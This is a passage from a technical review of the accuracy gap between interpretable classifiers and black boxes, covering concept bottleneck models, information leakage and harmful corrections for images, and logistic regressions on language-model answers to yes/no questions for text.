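| 32 | 71.8% |
| 64 | 73.2% |
| 112 | 73.2% |

The last 80 concepts add only 1.4 points of accuracy. But a short list is not always enough. On LAD, another collection of images with labelled attributes, accuracy was 35.4% with 32 concepts and 97.9% with 256.

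This model uses joint training, which could leak label information into the concepts, so Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which label errors could not influence g. That version was slightly more accurate than the jointly trained one with all 112 concepts, at 73.8%, and much more accurate with 16, at 72.1%.

Their results on corrections need more caution. After only three corrections on CelebA, a collection of face photos, the model predicted almost perfectly whether people had rated a face attractive. Three facts about a face are unlikely to settle such a subjective question. CelebA has 40 attributes, including attractiveness, and the model is listed as having 40 concepts, so attractiveness itself may have been one of them.

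### Concepts that depend on one another

Most concept models predict each concept separately from the image, so correcting one leaves the others as they were. If a birdwatcher confirms a black crown, the model does not become any more confident about a black throat. Park's latent class model does. It assumes a number of hidden profiles, such as "mostly black bird", and treats the concepts as independent within each profile:

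P(concepts | image) = Σₖ πₖ × P(c₁ | k) × P(c₂ | k) × …

Here πₖ is the probability that the bird in the image fits profile k. Suppose two profiles are equally likely. In one, a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of a black throat is then 0.5. If somebody confirms the black crown, the probability of the first profile rises to 0.9 by Bayes' theorem, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

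Nobody labels the profiles, and they don't have to match the species. One profile learned from the bird photos included blackbirds, a crow, a cowbird and a groove-billed ani, which belong to different families but are all black.

With hard concepts, this model identified 72.4% of the birds, five points more than Park's ordinary hard model. When a simulated user corrected the five most uncertain concepts, its accuracy rose to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard model. Modelling the dependence between concepts therefore improved accuracy, and the final step is still a weighted sum that a person can read.

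In practice, corrections would probably help less. The "true" values in these data describe the species, not the particular photo, so a correction can reveal the colour of a wing that the photo doesn't show. Real users also make mistakes. When Park made 20% of the answers wrong, the model's average accuracy over the series of corrections fell from 99.3% to 82.3%, or to 93.7% if the model allowed for that rate of error.

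Modeling dependence could let information about the class label leak through in another way, so Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. This made the concepts meaningless, so a model that relied on their meaning should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the latent class model's accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance. A *label-free* model, which gets its concepts from a language model and its concept labels from a network that matches images with text, still reached 65.3%, almost the same as with the correct labels. Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed every meaningless concept, so nobody would normally use such a model. But the test shows that a model can be accurate even when the names of its concepts are meaningless. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues,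 a label-free model had the highest accuracy on birds, 74.1%, and some of that may be due to leakage.

These bird results come from studies with different networks and training schedules, so they do not show which of the new methods is most accurate. Park's and Chen's experiments compare concept models with one another, so the figures from Galliamov and colleagues remain the best guide here to the accuracy gap between concept models and black boxes.

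### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The 112 bird concepts are enough to identify every species, but few real tasks have a complete set of concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts.

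*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then necessary and can be harmless. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the photos. A *hybrid* model, which passes 500 unnamed numbers to f along with the 22 concepts, identified 73.3%. Few people would accept a loss of 26 points, so Espinosa Zarlenga thinks a ban on leakage would make concept models useless for most real tasks.

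Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. First, the extra numbers must contain any information in the image about the label that the concepts leave out. Second, the information about each named concept must stay in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for label errors that remain after every named concept is set to its true value.

With this penalty, the hybrid model recognised concepts about as well as the independent one (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939), and it became more accurate as the researchers corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found that the two models shared, on average, 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the hybrid shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate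 model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

Parisini and colleagues object that a doctor cannot supervise a decision that depends on hidden information, or safely correct a concept that contains some of it. The second problem is less obvious in a hybrid model, which keeps the extra information in separate numbers, but those numbers can still interfere with corrections. Suppose a model grades arthritis by adding one grade for bone spurs to a hidden number. A knee with bone spurs has a true grade of 2. The model misses the spurs, but it has learned to make up for such mistakes through the hidden number, which is 2, so the total is correct. A doctor who notices the spurs and changes the concept to yes raises the grade to 3, which is wrong.

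Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions do not rule this out. For any amount, however large, there is a case where the second condition holds exactly, the first holds arbitrarily closely, and correcting the concepts increases the average squared error by more than that amount. The paper's co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors, so the two sides now agree on at least this point.

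The proof shows only that such cases exist. To find out how common they are, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. This matters because a busy user will rarely check all 50. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced the share to 51.4%.

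The harm was mostly small. With the first penalty alone, the worst average increase in loss along the way was 0.0054, and adding the second reduced it to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections was about 78% in every version. The harm was greater when the listed concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is also when the extra numbers are most useful.

The accuracy gap therefore depends on whether a hybrid model counts as interpretable. If it does, a designer can add unnamed numbers until the model is nearly as accurate as a black box. If only the named concepts may influence the decision, the gap in the 22-concept experiment is at least 26 points. Choosing the concepts more carefully could reduce it. The version of the Matryoshka model that kept label errors from influencing g reached 72.1% with 16 concepts, although its outputs were real numbers rather than yes/no answers and could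 still have carried some extra information.

A designer who uses a hybrid could report how much of each decision comes from the concepts. In Espinosa Zarlenga's model, f is a weighted sum, so its score divides exactly into a part from the 22 concepts and a part from the 500 unnamed numbers. A user who saw that most of the score came from the unnamed numbers would know not to rely on the list of concepts for that photo.

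## How large the gap is on text, with language-model answers as outputs

A language model can often recognise a concept in text from a description alone, whereas a model usually needs thousands of hand-labelled photos to recognise concepts in images. A designer can therefore write a few short questions in plain English, have a language model answer them for each text, and fit a logistic regression on the answers. The answers are the outputs, and the logistic regression is the combining rule.

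### Building a classifier from questions

Ludan and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 as the Text Bottleneck Model, named after the concept bottleneck models used for images. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), a language model proposes concepts, such as "service" and "food quality" for reviews, and the method trains an interpretable model on them. The method then uses the texts with the largest errors to find more concepts, and repeats the process several times. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the method needs several GPT-4 queries for every text, which limited its tests to samples of about 250 texts.

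Suppose a shop wants to predict which product reviews came with only one or two stars. It asks three yes/no questions about each review, and a logistic regression fitted to past reviews gives these weights:

| Question | Weight of a yes |
|---|---|
| Does the reviewer report a defect? | +2.5 |
| Does the reviewer ask for a refund? | +1.5 |
| Does the reviewer praise the product? | −1.0 |
| Constant | −2.0 |

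One reviewer says a backpack looks great but a strap ripped within a week, and asks for a refund. All three answers are yes, so the log-odds of a low rating are −2 + 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, a probability of 73%. If the language model overlooks the refund request, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. Anyone who compares the answers with the review can correct this mistake, just as a birdwatcher can correct a concept in an image model.

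### Typed decision models

An ordinary language model can answer such questions by generating text, but a program then has to extract the answers from the reply. Typed decision models avoid this step by returning probabilities. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the calculation. The model computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T)

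The sum is over all the options for that question. T is the temperature, a constant that developers can adjust to make the probabilities match observed frequencies. If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, a temperature of 1 gives "yes" a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 gives it 73%.

Jev, the first typed decision model, answers yes/no questions, chooses among up to 255 named options, and gives ratings on scales of two to ten levels. In a review of the first 28 papers on these models, Tang and Zheng found no accuracy advantage over having a program read an ordinary language model's probabilities for the same options. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost.

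According to Jev's documentation, each question is isolated from the others. Clef, a Cloudflare model, instead puts the text and all the questions into one prompt, and its final layers pass information between the questions. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* found that a shared prompt was as accurate as separate prompts and 1.6 times faster, but its answers were sensitive to the order of the questions. Isolation therefore takes more computing time but apparently does not reduce accuracy, at least on the individual questions.

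Isolation also means that related answers may not agree. A model might give a probability of 70% to "the reviewer wants a refund" and 50% to "the reviewer is happy to keep the product without a refund". These statements cannot both be true, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 100%. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) cites a study in which answers to logically linked questions broke the rules of probability in this way.

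### Errors that isolated answers share

Isolated answers are not statistically independent, because the same model reads the same text each time. Suppose a tenth of all reviews are sarcastic and the model takes sarcasm literally. When a reviewer writes that it was "a joy" to get a whole week out of a strap, the model may report praise, no defect and no anger, even though it answered the three questions separately. If each answer is wrong on 10% of reviews and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of reviews. If sarcasm causes all the errors, all three will be wrong on 10%.

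A logistic regression can give less weight to answers that tend to repeat one another, which limits the double counting that naive Bayes is prone to. But it can't detect when three answers about a review agree because of a single misreading. A person who sees the three answers may also take their agreement as confirmation.

Comparisons suggest that different models often make the same errors. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) sent the same requests to typed decision models from four companies. One of these, Jev, did badly on a group of tasks, probably because the labels followed rules it had not been given. The other three models also scored below the published classifiers on all 17 of these tasks that they attempted. Tang and Zheng warn that when a system passes difficult cases to a second model, that model may repeat the first one's confident errors.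 If separate models make the same mistakes, separate answers from one model probably do too, although these results concern whole tasks more than pairs of answers about one text.

Flaws in the text are another shared cause. Brom and Li found that a single typo could overturn a decision that a model had given a probability of 0.9999, and all the answers about a text depend on the same words, including any typos.

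A designer can measure how often the model's errors on different questions coincide by having people answer the same questions for a few hundred texts. If the model answers each of two questions wrong on 10% of texts, independent errors would coincide on 1%. If they coincide on 8%, the two questions provide much less separate evidence than they would if their errors were independent.

### When an option's name overrides its definition

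An option in a typed decision model usually has a short name and a written definition. A support desk might name one option "escalate" and define it as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund". The definition contains the rule, so the model's answer should depend on the definition.

Azizi and colleagues found that in several open models the answer depends mainly on the class names. On ordinary classification tasks, one version of the model Laya was about 85% accurate with or without the class definitions. The definitions were informative, since the model was still 80% accurate when it had the definitions but letters replaced the names. Azizi and colleagues also invented support tickets for which only the definitions gave the classification rule. On these, replacing meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 points.

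They traced the problem to how the software writes the prompt. Laya's prompt includes each option's name and definition, while the prompt for another model, Von, includes only the definition. When they removed the names from Laya's prompt, changing a name no longer had any effect. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to Von's prompt, Von's accuracy fell from 85% to 23%. Neither change required retraining. They did not test Jev, but they cite earlier work in which renaming the options changed Jev's answers.

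This undermines the check that makes such a classifier attractive, because an auditor who reads the definition of "escalate" may approve a rule that the model isn't applying. Azizi and colleagues recommend asking a question twice, changing only the option names, to see whether the probabilities move. They also found that every typed decision model they tested ignored negation in yes/no questions, so "Does the reviewer ask for a refund?" is safer than "Does the reviewer not ask for a refund?"

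### Replacing published classifiers with questions

Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much accuracy a classifier built from questions loses. They took 24 recent papers from leading conferences on language processing and replaced each paper's method with Jev, keeping the paper's test data and performance measure. With one question and no training, Jev beat the published method or came within half a point of it on 12 of the resulting 46 English test sets. It matched or beat the published method on only four of the 38 test sets where that method had trained on labels for the task.

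Shortfalls occurred most often because annotators had followed a rule that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Annotators gave this label to 150 of the test posts, while Jev, which applied the name's literal meaning, gave it to 85.

Šuppa and Kopčan then allowed 500 training labels, plus several hundred validation labels for choosing between versions. They did this for 13 configurations, each a test set or one of three scoring criteria for student essays. A program had Jev answer a question about each of 400 training texts and fitted a logistic regression to the probabilities in its answers. A language model was given the best questions so far and the worst errors, and generated 20 variants. After four rounds, the program combined the best questions and used the validation labels to choose the final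 set.

They report each result as the share of the gap that it closes:

share closed = (new score − Jev's first score) / (published score − Jev's first score)

One task is to decide whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral towards something. Jev first scored 60.7 and the published method scored 81.2, a gap of 20.5 points. The optimised questions scored 77.0, closing 16.3 points, or 80%, of that gap. The table gives the median over the 13 configurations.

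| Classifier | Median share of gap closed | Configurations on which it matched or beat the published method |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with one question and adjusted probabilities | 23% | 0 |
| Optimised questions with logistic regression | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model | 97% | 6 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the task. The encoders, which are older language models with a few hundred million parameters, did about as well as the questions. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, was more accurate than the questions by 3.7 points on average, and the difference was significant on six configurations. Finding the questions cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes, while fine-tuning Qwen took about an hour on an expensive graphics processor.

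The 3.7-point figure compares two different models, since Jev answered the questions and Qwen did the direct classification. Šuppa and Kopčan also had an untrained copy of Qwen answer the questions and fitted a new logistic regression to its answers. On average over the 13 configurations, this version scored 6.1 points below the fine-tuned Qwen. That gap may overstate how much Qwen loses by answering questions instead of classifying directly, because the program had optimised the questions for Jev.

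Jev's optimised questions were on average 6.3 points behind the best black box on each configuration. The black boxes considered included published methods that often had many more training labels. The gap ranged from 1.2 points on sorting scientific papers by field to 14.9 on scoring the organisation of student essays.

Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on eight of the configurations while looking at the test results, which could make the search look better than it is. However, the median was also 72% on the five configurations they added afterwards. The small number of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, leaving a 95% interval of 41% to 97% for the overall median.

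### How readable the optimised questions are

On six of the 13 configurations, the selected questions to Jev also included eight labelled training examples similar to the text. This makes the answer harder to explain, because it may depend on any of the eight, and the program chooses different examples for each text. On the seven configurations without examples, the questions closed a median 57% of the gap, compared with 75% for all 13 in the same run. The two medians cover different sets of tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much the examples helped.

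Other optimised questions are short but explain little. One task is to decide how two events in a news story relate in time. The selected classifier uses a single question with six options, such as that the second event was over before the first began. A logistic regression with 42 fitted numbers then converts the six probabilities into six labels. Because the question is almost a request for the label itself, a reader sees Jev's answer but not which parts of the story led to it.

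The search also favors questions for which Jev's answers predict the label, whether or not those answers are correct. If Jev reliably chose "after" when the right answer was "before", the logistic regression could learn to reverse its answers. The classifier would be accurate, but anyone who trusted its intermediate answers would be misled. This resembles leakage in concept models, although nobody trains Jev to produce the misleading answers.

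Some optimised questions state the missing rules in words, which is the most useful kind of explanation. But when Šuppa and Kopčan added only the sentences stating those rules to the original questions, scores rose by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full optimised questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes that are harder to put into words.

Repeating a request can also produce a different answer. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 2.7% of the labels changed, almost all of them ones Jev had given with low confidence. An auditor therefore needs the recorded answers, since asking again may not reproduce a borderline decision.

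### Ten yes/no features

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested a design closer to the three-question example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote ten yes/no features for each task and checked every text against them. A logistic regression then combined the answers. Over 15 rounds, Haiku received the cases the classifier got wrong and a measure of how much each feature helped, and proposed replacements for the weak ones. On a task about emotions, for example, it replaced a feature about exclamation marks, which occur with many emotions, with one about threats and aggression.

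| Task | Logistic regression on words | First ten features | Improved ten features | Haiku classifying directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions, 7 classes | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk, 2 classes | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On news articles, classifying from a language model's answers to ten yes/no questions was 8.4 points less accurate than asking the model for the class directly. The model can already interpret class names like "sports" and "business", and the ten answers leave out much of the information it extracts from the article.

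The interpretable classifier's large lead on the credit task mainly reflects a weak baseline. The data are the FICO loan records, written out as text. Haiku labelled 77% to 85% of applicants "at risk" when only about half were, so its direct answers were hardly better than guessing. XGBoost exceeded 70% accuracy on the same records, although with far more training cases. Some of the best features on this task were numerical tests that an ordinary program could check without a language model, such as whether an applicant had at least one account that was insolvent for over 60 days.

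Butler and colleagues split each task's 500 cases three times, held out a fifth for testing each time, and averaged the results. With 100 test cases, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. They did not fine-tune a model on any of the tasks, so the gap to the best black box could be larger than the table shows.

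Haiku answered all ten questions in one prompt, so changing one feature could alter its answers about the others.

### Whether the outputs or the combining rule lose the accuracy

To close the gap, a designer needs to know how much of it comes from the answers and how much from the logistic regression that combines them. The designer can find out by changing the answers while still combining them with logistic regression, and then keeping the original answers while changing the combining rule.

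Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, made both changes when predicting star ratings from the text of 40,000 Amazon reviews. All five ratings were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. One set of inputs described which words a review contained. Another added a sentiment score from BERT, an older language model already fine-tuned on product reviews. The accuracies are averages over four product categories.

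| Combining rule | Words only | Words and BERT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.5% | 55.4% |
| Small neural network | 50.8% | 50.4% |

With words alone, replacing the logistic regression with a neural network gained 0.3 points. Adding BERT's score to the logistic regression gained 4.9 points and made it slightly more accurate than BERT alone, at 54.6%. However, the network gained nothing from BERT's score, which suggests that it was inadequately trained and was a weak test of complex combining rules. BERT is also a black box that predicts stars, so a reader can see how much its score contributed but not why BERT gave that score.

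Šuppa and Kopčan's results support the same conclusion. On the eight configurations where they developed the search, they fitted the same type of logistic regression to the original question and to the optimised ones. The optimised questions scored 12.4 points higher on average on the validation data. The program had selected the questions using those same data, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

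A more direct test of the combining rule comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*. In their system, a language model lists yes/no factors that matter for a decision, such as an applicant's stable employment. It then judges up to 256 hypothetical combinations of these factors, using phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A logistic regression learns from these judgments, and includes a term for each pair of factors:

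log-odds = α + Σ βᵢfᵢ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

Each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. In a credit example, stable employment adds 1.82 and an acceptable debt ratio adds 1.67. An applicant with both gets another 0.62 for the combination, for a total of 4.11.

He and colleagues also tried a neural network with 16 hidden units in place of the logistic regression. The table gives the accuracy of each combining rule on three tasks, with Qwen-3-8B as the language model.

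| Combining rule | Stock movements | Credit | Everyday plans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single factors | 50.8% | 58.9% | 80.2% | 63.3% |
| Sum with pairs | 59.5% | 60.3% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| Small neural network | 60.2% | 61.1% | 81.0% | 67.4% |

The network scored 0.7 points higher than the sum with pairs, which was not statistically significant. Adding the pairs to a plain sum gained 3.4 points, nearly all on stock movements. With the larger Qwen-3-32B and five tasks, removing the pairs lowered the score by 7.6 points on average. So a combining rule can be too simple, but a modest number of pairs fixed most of the problem here. Seven factors give 21 pairs, and training sets many of their weights to zero.

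The network and the logistic regression both learned only from the language model's judgments about hypothetical cases. A complex rule trained on thousands of real outcomes might find patterns missing from those judgments. He and colleagues did not compare their system with a fine-tuned model either, so their results are better evidence about the choice of combining rule than about the gap to black boxes.

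Additivity can lower accuracy much more when it applies inside the language model. Brom and Li report that an additive final stage in a typed decision model, which would allow exact explanations of its decisions, lowers accuracy by about 30 points. Adding up answers to well-chosen questions probably works better because the model handles word order, negation and context before the answers are added.

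He and colleagues also examined 50 errors per task to find which step caused them. With the smallest model, Qwen-3-4B, wrong factor values caused 58% of the errors and the combining rule caused 27%. In one example of a wrong factor value, an executive had dismissed a proposal without reviewing the data, but the model answered that the executive had evaluated it thoroughly. Qwen-3-32B got this right. With that model, wrong factor values caused 32% of the errors and the combining rule caused 43%. Because the larger model made fewer errors overall, these shares mean that it made far fewer errors from wrong factor values but about as many from the combining rule. As language models get better at answering the questions, the combining rule is likely to account for more of the remaining loss.

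Accuracy can also suffer when the questions omit a relevant factor. For a set of German loan applications, three credit analysts listed nine factors and the language model listed seven, six of which were also on the analysts' list. The model's list left out the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor. Adding these raised accuracy by 2.3 points, about three times the neural network's gain on its three tasks, and the classifier remained easy to read.
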